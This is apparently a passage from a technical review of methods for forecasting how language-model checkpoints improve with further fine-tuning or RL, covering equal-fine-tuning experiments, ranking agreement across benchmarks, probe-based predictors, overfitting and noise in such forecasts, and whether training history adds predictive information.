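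They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report more of these practices, and fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, and c is the point at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and r is the accuracy from guessing. The researchers were most interested in θ, the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining compute. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and fitted the formula again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems.

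To check their explanation, they also recreated the advantage artificially. They took only older models, gave some copies one pass over the task data, and compared them with copies that had not received it. Equal fine-tuning removed nearly all of the gap in both experiments:

| Comparison | Test | Gap before equal fine-tuning | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
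| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with and without task training | MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Older models with and without task training | GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

A further experiment suggests that part of the newer models' advantage was familiarity with the format. On ARC and HellaSwag, testers usually compare the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, and newer models had no significant advantage under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as in MMLU, newer models had a large advantage. The questions were the same, so memorising them is unlikely to explain the difference.

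The older models gained much more from equal fine-tuning than the newer ones because they started from lower scores. Both groups finished at about the same level for the same pretraining compute, so the larger gains don't show that the older models were better learners. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the largest gain from a probe could likewise choose the least prepared one. To avoid this, the developer could start measuring plasticity only after every candidate has had enough training to learn the format, or compare final levels, which a small difference in preparation affects less.

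### What equal fine-tuning does to the single score

If differences in preparation cause some of the differences between benchmark rankings, preparing every model equally should make the rankings more alike. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions for five passes, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and tested each one on the same benchmark's other questions. To save computing power, they trained only a small set of added weights in each model.

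Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. Its average over pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks on average put a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest changes involved benchmarks that had seemed unusual, such as NQ-Open, whose average agreement with the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

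Sampling noise explains little of this improvement. When the researchers counted statistically insignificant differences as ties, the average still rose from 0.58 to 0.77. Their choice of benchmarks could matter more. They left out five on which over a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning, so the results apply to tasks that models can learn from brief training.

The first principal component of the scores also explained more of the variance after fine-tuning (86%) than before it (70%). Among Qwen models alone, it explained 93% after fine-tuning. This is the strongest evidence so far for using one number to compare models' potential. It also suggests that some of the unevenness in an ordinary behavioural profile reflects which tasks a model has been trained on, and will disappear if all the models get the same training on those tasks.

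The result is less helpful for choosing between neighbouring checkpoints, again because of restriction of range. The first component rises with pretraining compute, which varied enormously among the 61 models but hardly differs between two late checkpoints of one run. Most of the difference between those checkpoints could lie in the 7% to 14% of variance that the first component doesn't explain.

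The same pattern appears in *No Second Run*, which gave six separate base models the same Tiny-SFT data. The general average covers the 13 tests described above, and the specialised average covers five tests of long documents, factual knowledge and learning from material in the prompt.

| Base model | Base average | General average after SFT | Specialised average after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.67 | 83.76 | 20.54 |
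| 801-30B-A3B | 73.13 | 81.34 | 28.70 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 73.07 | 79.88 | 10.54 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 68.49 | 78.82 | 13.48 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.16 | 78.27 | 11.36 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 55.73 | 63.48 | 10.72 |

The base average predicted the models' exact order on the general tests, although the same kind of average was a poor predictor for the later checkpoints of 801-30B-A3B. The base scores span 21 points, compared with 1.2 for those checkpoints. On the specialised tests, however, 801-30B-A3B moved from second to first and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning fell from third to last, so a developer who needed a model for long documents would have wanted separate measurements.

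A developer may be able to compare base models without fine-tuning them. Zhang and colleagues collected articles, questions and scientific abstracts from 2025, which the models couldn't have seen in pretraining, and measured each model's loss on them. Among base models, ranking by loss before fine-tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. For models that had already learned to follow instructions, the average τ was only 0.51. Loss on fresh text is therefore a good first filter for base models, while a probe is more useful for models that have been through SFT.

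### A probe that uses reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning every model on task data requires suitable training examples, which many benchmarks lack. Wang and Heckel replaced SFT with a form of RL that needs only one labelled example. In the first stage, the model trains on this example with GRPO until it learns what kind of answer to give. In the second, it makes 32 attempts at each of the benchmark's own questions. The training program rewards the attempts that agree with the most common answer, so this stage doesn't need the correct answers.

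Like fine-tuning, this made the rankings agree more closely. Across a group of open models, the correlation between results on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The results also depended much less on the data, as changing the labelled example altered MATH-500 accuracy by less than 1 point, compared with the 16-point range for SFT on different datasets. To check whether training on test questions inflated the scores, the researchers trained several models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on both halves. The scores were almost identical.

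The method also greatly reduced the apparent benefit of earlier post-training. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher than the base model on average, but the gap nearly vanished after the RL probe. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a gap of 49.4 points on MATH-500 shrank to 5.75. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's solutions and kept its advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning were really gains in familiarity with the task. But the probe is itself RL on mathematics, so it may instead have taught the base model some of the reasoning that the other versions had already learned. Under either explanation, a developer about to run similar RL may find that an early lead does not last.

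The first stage was essential on an unfamiliar task. Without it, a small Qwen model learning to diagnose patients from hospital records answered "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. Its attempts agreed with one another and earned high rewards, but its accuracy was 25%. A developer using this probe should therefore check accuracy on a few labelled questions, because rewards can also rise when the model gives the same answer regardless of the question.

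The researchers compared running times on only one model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and the RL probe was faster than SFT. Testing the model on GSM8K took 19 minutes. Testing with the RL probe took 126 minutes, 6.6 times as long as testing alone, while testing with SFT took over 10 hours, 32 times as long. Much of the difference between the two methods comes from the large SFT dataset, so a smaller one would narrow it. Majority voting works badly for writing code because agreement between attempts doesn't reliably show that a program is correct. For a coding model, the developer would have to run each program against tests, as in ordinary RL.

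## Testing whether a profile improves the forecast

A training probe directly measures how a checkpoint responds to further training, but the developer has to train every candidate. A behavioural profile only requires testing the stored weights, so it would save compute if it forecast that response well enough. A researcher can test this on models whose further training has already finished, by fitting one predictor of the response that uses the capability score alone and another that uses both the score and the profile, then comparing their errors on held-out models.

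### Designing a fair comparison

A simple way to express the result is

improvement = 1 − (mean squared error with the profile) / (mean squared error with the score alone)

If the typical error is 2.0 points with the score alone and 1.8 points with the profile, the improvement is 1 − 1.8²/2.0² = 0.19. A clearly positive value on new models is evidence that the score alone is not sufficient for the forecast. A value near or below zero is harder to interpret, because the profile may contain nothing useful or the researcher may have had too few models to learn how to use it.

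Both predictors should include whatever the developer already knows, such as the training step. In *No Second Run*, the training step predicted the score after SFT much better than the base score did. A profile might have beaten the base score in that run only because it indicated which checkpoints came later.

A researcher who wants to know whether profiles work in general has to hold out whole model families. Models from one family share much of their training data and often have similar strengths, so a flexible predictor can infer a model's family from its profile and predict whatever happened to the other members. This would help a developer forecasting another member of the same family, but it could fail on an unfamiliar one. For checkpoints, the equivalent is to hold out whole training runs, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical.

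### More measurements than the models can support

A predictor with many inputs can overfit, meaning that it fits the known models well by matching their random errors. Suppose a researcher uses ordinary linear regression to predict an outcome for n models from a profile of p normally distributed measurements. Even if the measurements are unrelated to the outcome, they will appear to explain, on average, a share p/(n − 1) of its variance in the fitted models.

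On new models, the extra measurements make the forecast worse unless they are informative enough to make up for the errors in their estimated weights. Compared with a predictor that uses only the average of the profile, the full profile breaks even when it explains a share

(p − 1) / (n − 3)

of the variance that the average leaves unexplained. For a profile with 18 entries, such as the one from ADeLe, this gives:

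| Models in the fit | Variance that 18 meaningless measurements appear to explain | Share of the remaining variance the profile must explain to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 62% | 63% |
| 100 | 18% | 18% |
| 300 | 6% | 6% |

With 30 models, a profile could explain half of what the score misses and still forecast worse than the score alone because of overfitting. Researchers can reduce the number of models needed by penalising large weights or by combining the measurements into a few components. They have to choose the size of the penalty and the number of components without looking at the held-out models, or they will overfit those choices to the held-out models.

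### When the starting score is on both sides

The gain G is the final score F minus the starting score s, so an error in s appears in G with the opposite sign. If a researcher uses the same s to predict G, this shared error will make the two correlated even when there is no real relationship between them.

Imagine a group of checkpoints that all truly gain exactly 5 points. Let Vₐ be the variance of their true starting abilities, Vₑ the variance of the error in the starting score, and Vᵤ the variance of the error in the final score. The correlation between the measured starting score and the measured gain is then

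−Vₑ / √((Vₐ + Vₑ) · (Vₑ + Vᵤ))

The correlation is −0.5 if all three standard deviations are 1 point, which is plausible for late checkpoints of one run. A developer could easily conclude that weaker checkpoints are more plastic. If the models' abilities instead have a standard deviation of 20 points, the same errors produce a correlation of only about −0.04.

The shared error can also make two training runs look more alike than they are. If two runs start from the same model and a researcher subtracts the same noisy starting score from each final score, both gains contain that score's error. With the standard deviations above, otherwise unrelated gains would have a correlation of 0.5.

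Testing the starting model twice removes the false correlation. The researcher uses one score as the predictor and subtracts the other from the final score to calculate the gain. When comparing two runs, the researcher subtracts a separate starting score from each run's final score.

Another option is to forecast F and compare errors in points. These errors are the same for F and G as long as both predictors include s. Only the share of variance explained differs. For example, if final scores have a variance of 100, gains have a variance of 25 and the mean squared error is 10, the same forecasts explain 90% of the variance in final scores and 60% of the variance in gains.

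### Predicting gains on individual problems

Duan measured how large this difference is by studying which mathematics problems a model learns to solve across eight post-training runs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Duan used competition problems that the base model solved at least once but in fewer than about 10% of attempts, and recorded how much the pass rate on each problem rose.

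A weak forecast can mean that the measurement is poor or that the outcome is largely random. To separate these explanations, Duan split the runs from one base model into two halves many times and calculated how well the average gains in the two halves agreed. If the correlation between halves is r, the reliability of the average over all the runs is

R = 2r / (1 + r)

and no measurement made before training should be expected to have a correlation above √R with that average. For example, if r is 0.80, then R is 0.89 and the limit is 0.94. A measurement with correlation ρ captures a share ρ²/R of the variance that could be explained at all.

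The measurements included the base model's pass rate, several measures of the probability the model assigned to a correct solution, and the pass rate of a larger model from the same family. The table shows their rank correlations with the average gain and the share of explainable variance that the best measurement or combination captured.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
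| Probability of the least likely step in a correct solution | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Larger model's pass rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| All measurements combined by linear regression | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Highest correlation to be expected | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Explainable variance captured in gains | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Explainable variance captured in final accuracy | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The measurements captured roughly twice as much of the explainable variance in final accuracy as in gains. The contrast was greater on easier problems. Among problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill already solved more than half the time, its pass rate correlated at 0.90 with final accuracy and −0.79 with the gain. Most of that negative correlation is probably real, since a problem with a 95% pass rate can improve by only 5 percentage points.

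Combining the measurements was no better than using the best one, apparently because they contained much the same information. Labels for each problem's topic, number of steps and other visible features captured only 2% of the explainable variance for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. A profile that divides mathematics into topics may therefore be too coarse to show what RL will improve.

The best predictor of a new run's gains was the set of gains from an earlier run by a different group. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the average correlation between the two was 0.52, compared with 0.36 for the best measurement of the base model. But these gains were all calculated from the same starting pass rates. When Duan gave the two runs separate starting samples, the earlier run's correlation fell to 0.37 and that of the best base-model measurement fell to 0.28, which narrowed the gap from 0.16 to 0.09. For Qwen2.5-Math,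 the earlier run's correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.28.

Removing the shared error probably caused some of this fall, but the separate samples were also smaller. With 64 attempts instead of 256, the standard error of a 5% pass rate is 2.7 points instead of 1.4, and this extra noise lowers every correlation. The fall from 0.52 to 0.37 is therefore an upper estimate of how much the shared starting score inflated the result.

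Even a perfect forecast of the pattern shared across independent runs would explain only 28% of the variance in a single run's gains for DeepSeek-R1-Distill and 36% for Qwen2.5-Math. Sampling noise accounted for another 5% and 7%, respectively, and the rest was specific to each run.

Duan's results concern which problems one model will improve on, but a developer choosing a checkpoint needs to know which model will improve most. Still, the shared pattern depends heavily on the base model. On 152 problems that both models sometimes solved, the two models' average gains had a correlation of only 0.25. Two models with similar pass rates on a set of problems can therefore learn to solve different ones.

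### Combining indicators to rank 50 variants

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared 50 variants of one model with a billion parameters. They made the variants by continuing the model's pretraining on 100 billion tokens with different training objectives, data mixtures and learning rates. They then fine-tuned every variant on three groups of tasks: commonsense reasoning, answering questions with the help of retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory.

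The researchers tried to predict which of two variants would score higher after SFT, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They had five indicators for each variant. Two were perplexities, one for predicting the next token and one for filling gaps in a text. The other three were scores on the three groups of tasks before SFT, with one or five worked examples in the prompt. They combined the indicators using a classifier made of many small decision trees, which they trained on a random 60% of the variants and tested on pairs from the other 40%. They repeated this with 20 random splits.

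| Predictor | Commonsense | With documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 30.6% | 36.6% | 33.1% |
| Average of all five indicators | 61.2% | 58.5% | 54.0% |
| Score with documents before SFT | 68.7% | 72.4% | 68.3% |
| Classifier using all five indicators | 75.3% | 72.7% | 75.3% |

The classifier made less than half as many errors as perplexity. On commonsense tasks, for example, its error rate was 24.7%, compared with 69.4% for perplexity. But perplexity is a weak baseline here, since random guessing would also make fewer errors. Compared with the best single indicator, the classifier reduced errors by about 21% on commonsense tasks, 1% on tasks with documents and 22% on tasks from memory.

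The comparison with the average comes closest to testing a profile against a single score. The classifier was right 14 to 21 percentage points more often than the average of the same five indicators. However, that average is not much like a capability score, because it treats low perplexity as a good sign when it was a bad sign among these variants. The classifier could learn to reverse how perplexity was scored, which accounts for some of its advantage. An average of benchmark scores is less likely to include an indicator scored in the wrong direction.

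The published results for each variant suggest why perplexity failed. Some variants learned to fill gaps instead of predicting the next token, which made their next-token perplexity worse but often helped them after SFT. For all seven training objectives, the variant with the highest learning rate also had worse perplexity than the one with the lowest, but a better commonsense score after SFT.

The best indicator may also have succeeded partly because it separated variants by learning rate. In six of the seven objectives, the variants with the two highest learning rates scored 42% to 43% with documents before SFT, while those with lower rates scored 35% to 38%. The indicator could therefore be much less useful to a developer whose candidates all had the same learning rate.

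Random splits make it hard to check whether a profile improves the forecast, because nearly every variant in the test set has closely related variants in the training set. The published table includes two pairs of variants that differ only in whether their training text had source labels, and within each pair the values on all five indicators are identical. A stricter test would hold out every variant with a given objective or learning rate.

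The advantage also depended on the type of classifier. Zeng and colleagues tried logistic regression and a small neural network with the same indicators. Both beat the best single indicator on commonsense tasks but did worse than it on the other two groups of tasks. Overfitting could easily be the reason, because the classifiers had about 30 variants to learn from and 20 inputs calculated from the five indicators.

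All of these results concern the final score, and the ranking of gains can be different. One variant rose from 61.6% on the commonsense tasks before SFT to 69.8% after it, a gain of 8.2 points. Another rose from 56.5% to 75.3%, a gain of 18.8 points. Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether the five indicators could have predicted this difference.

The classifier was also least reliable on close pairs, where a developer would most want help. Its accuracy was near 50% for the 20% of pairs with the smallest differences after SFT and around 90% for the 20% with the largest. It is better suited to narrowing a list of variants than to choosing the best one, since the best variant was always among the seven or eight it ranked highest.

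### When the model stays the same and the data changes

A researcher can forecast much more accurately with over a thousand training runs to learn from. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, more than 1,300 times with different datasets and settings. They trained only a small set of added weights and measured the final accuracy on MMLU, averaged over three random seeds.

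Luo and colleagues' predictor uses 24 measurements of each planned run. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, the share of near-duplicates and how poorly the base model predicts the text. The other ten come from a 100-step training probe and include how quickly and steadily the loss falls, how consistent the gradients are and how flat the loss surface is. They chose these 24 from more than 50 candidates without using the held-out runs, which protects the test from one source of overfitting.

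On 370 held-out runs, the typical errors (root mean squared errors) were:

| Predictor | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Extending the loss curve from the probe | 7.43 points |
| Dataset measurements only | 3.50 points |
| Probe measurements only | 3.38 points |
| Speed at which the loss falls in the probe | 3.33 points |
| Results from smaller models | 2.11 points |
| All 24 measurements | 1.47 points |

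Combining the two sets of measurements clearly helped here, since using either alone more than doubled the error. The probe took only about eight minutes. Extending it to 200 steps raised that to about 12 minutes and hardly improved the forecasts.

These results provide little evidence about whether a capability profile helps to choose between models. Every run started from the same model, so the profile before training was always the same, and adding it to the predictor could not have changed any forecast. The measurements show how the outcome varies with the data and settings, and the probe shows how this particular model reacts to them.

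The test may also be easier than forecasting a run on a new dataset. Luo and colleagues made their datasets from public collections by sampling, selecting subjects, adding up to 20% wrong labels and generating similar examples. They assigned runs to the training and test groups at random, so variants of one collection could appear in both. Holding out whole collections would show how much the predictor relies on this overlap.

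The final scores also varied widely. The published errors imply a standard deviation of about 17 points, and only 44% of the held-out runs finished above 50% on MMLU. Detecting runs that will go badly is easier than picking the best of several good ones. If a developer fully trained only the runs with a forecast above 50%, about 97% of them would finish above 50%. Using 70% for both the forecast and the final score, only about 28% of the selected runs would succeed.

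Luo and colleagues trained separate predictors for two other base models, using about 400 runs per model. The typical error was 3.75 points for Qwen2-0.5B and 5.02 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They don't claim that a predictor fitted to one model would work unchanged on another, and they expect a very different model to need some training runs of its own.

### Models that keep improving during a task

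Research on agents working on long tasks gives some evidence that a model's performance level and its improvement depend on different strengths. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied 71 research and engineering tasks in which a model works for hours, testing and revising its solution. The improvement comes from more computation on one task and isn't plasticity, because the model's weights don't change.

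The researchers compared each model's scores on 29 ordinary benchmarks with its final score on the long tasks and with its continued improvement, measured by the share of tasks on which it was still making progress near the end. In systems and software engineering, the final score was more closely related to benchmarks for building and running software, such as SWE-bench Pro, and continued improvement to benchmarks for scientific reasoning, such as GPQA.

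Each of these comparisons used only four or five models. With five models, a benchmark that ranked them at random would have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with the outcome about 12% of the time. On average, three or four of 29 such benchmarks would reach this level by chance. Many benchmarks also rank models similarly, so when one reaches this level by luck, several others probably will too. The overall difference between the two outcomes persisted when the researchers removed any one model, so it is more credible than any single benchmark's result.

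Continued improvement can also be a sign of a slow start. In one category, three models had made at least 91% of their eventual gains after 60% of the allowed time, while a fourth had made only 71.5%. The fourth model had a larger share of its progress left to make, but a developer wouldn't necessarily prefer it.

Zheng and colleagues also used the 29 scores to forecast progress. They reduced the scores to five components, then fitted one set of weights for the starting level and another for growth. Two models with similar early scores can therefore have different forecasts. The typical error on later scores was 2.31 points. The error was 2.66 points when the researchers replaced the components with labels that only identified each model, so the benchmark scores added some information.

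The forecasts covered later hours of work by the same models the researchers used for fitting. Five components are enough to give each of four or five models its own starting level and growth rate, although a penalty on large weights limits this. The small improvement over plain labels therefore doesn't show that the profile would work for a new model.

### The missing comparison

None of these four studies tests whether a full capability profile predicts new models' gains from training better than the profile's average does. Kang and colleagues came closer to this test, but with only one extra measurement. They fitted predictors of results after RL to half of their models, then compared how well pass@64 and pass@1 predicted the results of the other half.

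Researchers could compare a single score with a profile using data like those of Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, who tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks before and after equal fine-tuning. For each benchmark, one predictor would estimate a model's final score from its average score before fine-tuning, and another would use all 24 of its scores before fine-tuning. Both would also use the model's size and pretraining compute. The researchers would leave out one model family at a time and compare the two predictors' errors on that family.

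Even 61 models would be a small sample for this test. By the formula above, ordinary regression on all 24 scores would have to explain about 40% of the variation that the average missed just to predict as well as the average alone, and holding out families would leave fewer models for fitting the regression. A profile of three scores chosen in advance would need to explain only about 3%. The score on the skill the developer plans to train is an obvious candidate, because the overall average cannot distinguish a model that is weak in that skill from one with the same average that has already mastered it.

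## Whether the training history adds to present measurements

A profile describes a checkpoint at one moment, and the training history records how the checkpoint reached that state. The history improves a forecast only if checkpoints with the same present measurements respond differently to further training and their histories predict which will respond better.

Training history can affect a model without adding anything to present measurements. Suppose that training on code before mathematics produces a different model from training on mathematics before code. A developer may still be able to find the whole difference by testing the two models today. The history is worth adding only if it helps predict something that those tests don't reveal.

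### Why a complete state leaves nothing for history to add

Let zₜ be the complete state of a training run after t updates. Each update calculates the next state from the current one:

zₜ₊₁ = U(zₜ, dₜ, cₜ)

where dₜ is the next batch of data and cₜ the settings, such as the learning rate. Applying the formula again gives zₜ₊₂, then zₜ₊₃, and so on, and nothing from before step t ever enters the calculation. Two runs that reach the same state by different routes will therefore stay identical if they receive the same data and settings from then on.

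The weights are only part of this state. An optimiser with momentum also keeps a running average m of past gradients, and updates each weight w by

m ← 0.9 · m + 0.1 · g, then w ← w − η · m

where g is the new gradient. Suppose two copies of a network both have w = 1, but recent training has left m at 0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other. They behave identically. If the next gradient is 0 for both and η is 0.1, their weights become 0.955 and 1.045. A developer could predict this from m, or from a record of the recent gradients, so the history can stand in for a part of the state that nobody measured. If the next training stage starts with a new optimiser, m is 0 in both copies and the difference disappears.

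*CropCop* (2026), which describes a plant-disease classifier trained in short sessions, lists what a program must save to resume a run exactly. The list includes the weights, the optimiser's averages, the learning-rate schedule, the random-number generators and the position in the data. *Checkmate* (2025) tested a system for saving and restoring runs by halting an image classifier's training during every second update and restoring its weights and optimiser state. Over 500 updates, the interrupted run's loss curve overlapped completely with that of an uninterrupted run. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which requires two continuations from the same checkpoint and seed to agree in every bit.

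A model's outputs describe it much less completely. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, briefly trained two copies of an image classifier on the same images with different distortions, then gave both copies the same further training. They measured how far apart the copies' predictions were before and after the further training. When they carried over the optimiser's memory, the gap widened significantly in 35 of 50 setups and narrowed in 12. When they reset the optimiser between the two steps, the gap widened in 22 setups and narrowed in 25. The reset reversed the direction of the change in 14 setups.

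The reset left the weights and predictions unchanged at that moment, so a forecast based on either alone would have missed its effect. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also argue that a widening gap alone shows that the predictions omit something relevant. This is less convincing, because training could turn predictions of 55% and 45% into 90% and 10% even if the predictions omitted nothing relevant. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis don't claim that the past has any influence beyond the weights and the optimiser state.

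### A test with 42 histories

Hofmann and Mäder asked whether a summary of the training history improves a forecast based on detailed measurements of the current state. They used small networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. Each network learned 12 tasks in turn, with 100 updates per task, and then spent 400 updates on an "anchor" task that was the same for every network. The 12 tasks followed one of three regimes:

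- In the repetitive regime, the network cycled through three tasks.
- In the diverse regime, every task was new.
- In the conflicting regime, the tasks alternated between one very similar to the anchor task and one nearly opposite to it.

The 12 histories in each regime shared one sequence of tasks but differed in their initial weights and training batches. Six more histories, used only to check the probe, followed the repetitive regime but had some units reset to new random weights at intervals. The researchers fitted their predictors to 24 of the 36 ordinary histories, used six to choose between versions of the predictors, and kept the other six for the final test.

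At four points during the anchor task, a copy of the network received 100 updates on a new task, and the average fall in loss was recorded as Y. The baseline predictor of Y used 748 measurements of the network at that point, including its loss on the new task, the size of its weights and gradients, the activity of its units, and how much one trial update reduced its loss. The 100 updates always started with a new optimiser, so the network's weights determined the expected value of Y. Training history could therefore improve the prediction only by supplying information about the weights that the 748 measurements missed.

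The main history model took as input a record of each block of 100 updates, listing the task and the starting and ending loss, and compressed it into at most four numbers. The researchers required in advance that these numbers reduce the forecasting error by at least 10%, with a 90% interval for the reduction entirely above zero. They also tried a larger recurrent network and, after seeing the first result, a simpler fixed summary of the history.

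| Predictor | Error on the six test histories | Gain over the baseline | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current measurements only | 1.328 | – | – |
| With a compact history | 1.612 | −21.4% | −91.9% to 8.1% |
| With a larger history model | 1.644 | −23.8% | −96.6% to 30.0% |
| With a fixed summary of the history | 1.340 | −0.9% | −2.4% to 1.3% |

Adding the compact history made the forecast worse, and even the top of the interval for the gain is below the required 10%. With a whole regime held out, the average gain was −80.3%. It was 45.7% for the repetitive regime but −245.7% for the diverse one.

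Overfitting explains at least part of this failure. The larger history model had a lower error than the baseline on the 24 histories used for fitting (0.289 vs. 0.326) but a much higher error on the six used for selection (1.185 vs. 0.642). The fixed summary was less prone to overfitting and had almost the same error as the baseline, so its result is better evidence that the history added little than the larger model's failure is.

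The experiment had only six test histories, too few to detect a modest benefit. Hofmann and Mäder estimate that they would need 195 to 276 test histories to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10%, and 723 to 1,035 for a gain of 5%. The experiment also used only three task sequences, and every checkpoint came at least 100 updates into the anchor task, when differences between the regimes may already have faded.

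The baseline was not very accurate either. After scaling, the responses had a standard deviation of 1 among the fitting histories. If the test responses had the same average and spread, always guessing the average would give an error of about 1, which is lower than any error in the table. The test used new tasks as well as new histories, and none of the predictors was accurate on them. The current measurements were still useful, because a model without them had an error of 3.364.

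A more direct approach is to look for checkpoints that match on present measurements but respond differently. Among 1,584 pairs from different regimes, Hofmann and Mäder found 670 with similar measurements. The baseline already predicted different responses for all but one of these pairs, and that one responded similarly. Hofmann and Mäder had wanted at least eight pairs with similar measurements and similar predicted responses but different actual responses. They found none, but with only one pair left to check, they had almost no chance of finding any.

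### Checking the probe

A history can't improve the forecast of a response that is mostly noise. Hofmann and Mäder therefore repeated some probes with different training batches and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from real differences between checkpoints:

ICC = V_c / (V_c + V_r)

where V_c is the variance between checkpoints and V_r the variance between repeats. They required at least 0.80. The correlation was 0.996 for new tasks similar to the anchor task and 0.964 for unrelated ones, but only 0.781 for tasks that conflicted with it (0.798 / (0.798 + 0.224)).

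The other check tested whether the probe could detect a known change. The researchers rescaled a quarter of the hidden units in each layer, which changes how a network learns but not its outputs. They then measured how much the probe's results shifted beyond the usual difference between repeats. The probe failed the check, which required a median shift of at least 0.25. The median shift was 0.205 when they halved the incoming weights and 0.044 when they doubled them.

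Because the probe failed both checks, the researchers recorded the hypothesis as neither supported nor rejected, as the rules fixed in advance required. They then revised the measurement. Averaging three repeats raised the reliability for conflicting tasks to 0.940. For the rescaling check, they used stronger changes, 12 histories and only the first 85 of the 100 updates. Multiplying the incoming weights by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 produced median shifts of 0.208, 0.684 and 1.447, so the probe responded more strongly to larger changes.

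These results make the probe more credible, but they came from a procedure that the researchers revised after seeing the first results. The forecasts in the table are for single probes over all 100 updates, so for conflicting tasks, the outcome the predictors had to forecast was noisier than the figure of 0.940 suggests.

The histories with reset units show how quickly a past event can lose its influence. The researchers gave new random weights to the 25 least active units in each hidden layer every 400 updates. The probe clearly separated these networks from the others immediately after a reset, but not 100 or 200 updates later. It detected a small difference after 300 updates, which the researchers can't explain. Knowing that a reset took place 200 updates ago would apparently not have helped a forecaster predict the next 100 updates.

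### Forecasting the end of a run

In the second study, Hofmann and Mäder tried to forecast further ahead, predicting the final test error of a run still in progress. They trained 1,560 small networks for up to 240 epochs to approximate mathematical functions from 13 families, such as polynomials and solutions of differential equations. They fitted their predictors to 1,000 runs from 12 families and tested them on the remaining family, repeating this for each family in turn. The prediction errors below are average absolute errors in the logarithm of the final test error.

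| Predictor | After 12 epochs | After 24 epochs | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current validation error, taken as the forecast | 0.680 | 0.496 | 0.319 |
| Fitted model using the latest measurements | 0.545 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| Fitted model using a compact history | 0.474 | 0.392 | 0.316 |

After 12 epochs, the compact history beat the current validation error by 30.3%, with a 90% interval of 15.8% to 39.4%. After 48 epochs, the advantage was 0.8%, with an interval of −19.8% to 15.2%, so the two were indistinguishable.

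The 30.3% reduction overstates what the history contributed because the baseline forecast assumes that the network will stop improving, which is a poor assumption early in a run. A model fitted to the latest measurements alone can learn how much networks usually improve, and it achieved about two thirds of the reduction. Compared with that model, the compact history's advantage after 12 epochs was 13.1% (interval 2.4% to 23.7%). This advantage disappeared when the predictors could learn from runs in all 13 families.

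In a smaller study in the same paper, Hofmann and Mäder forecast the final accuracy of 72 image-classification runs from the first 6 of 60 epochs. The best model using the training history had an average error of 6.8 percentage points, while simply using the current accuracy as the forecast gave an error of 28.7 points. But a simple curve fitted to the current accuracy and the type of network had an error of 6.7 points, so the large apparent benefit of the history came from comparing a fitted forecast with an unfitted one.

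Hofmann and Mäder suggest that training history is useful only until the current state becomes informative about the outcome. A network's error after 12 epochs is a poor guide to its final error, whereas detailed measurements of its present state may already predict how it will respond to the next 100 updates. They acknowledge that they formed this interpretation after seeing the results. Their two main studies also differ in networks, tasks and measurements, so how far ahead the outcome lies may not explain why their results differ. A proper test would vary that distance within one set of runs. They make no claim about language models.

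### Equal scores with different futures

Models with equal scores can later develop differently. Wang (2026), in *Training, learning and inference*, recorded 13 runs of nanoGPT, a program for training small language models, and looked for moments at which different runs had similar loss, accuracy, training step or other simple measurements. After those moments, the runs' abilities could develop differently. An ability that had appeared in one run could also decline and then recover.

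This agrees with the RL experiments in which checkpoints of similar accuracy improved by different amounts, but it is weaker evidence. Wang doesn't report how many pairs matched, how close the matches were or how far the later results diverged. A few counterexamples can disprove the claim that equal scores always lead to equal later results, but they can't show how often a developer would be misled. Two runs that start from the same state can also diverge by chance if they receive different batches. To rule this out, an experimenter would continue training from each matched state several times and check whether results differ more between states than between repeats.

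Another experiment in the same paper supports Hofmann and Mäder. Wang tested which information helps to explain how a model's answers change after one update. The training history added no stable improvement once the analysis included the model's current preference for the right answer, the effect of the update on that answer, and the state of the weights and optimiser. One update is an even shorter span than 100, so this doesn't show that history is useless for forecasting a whole training stage.

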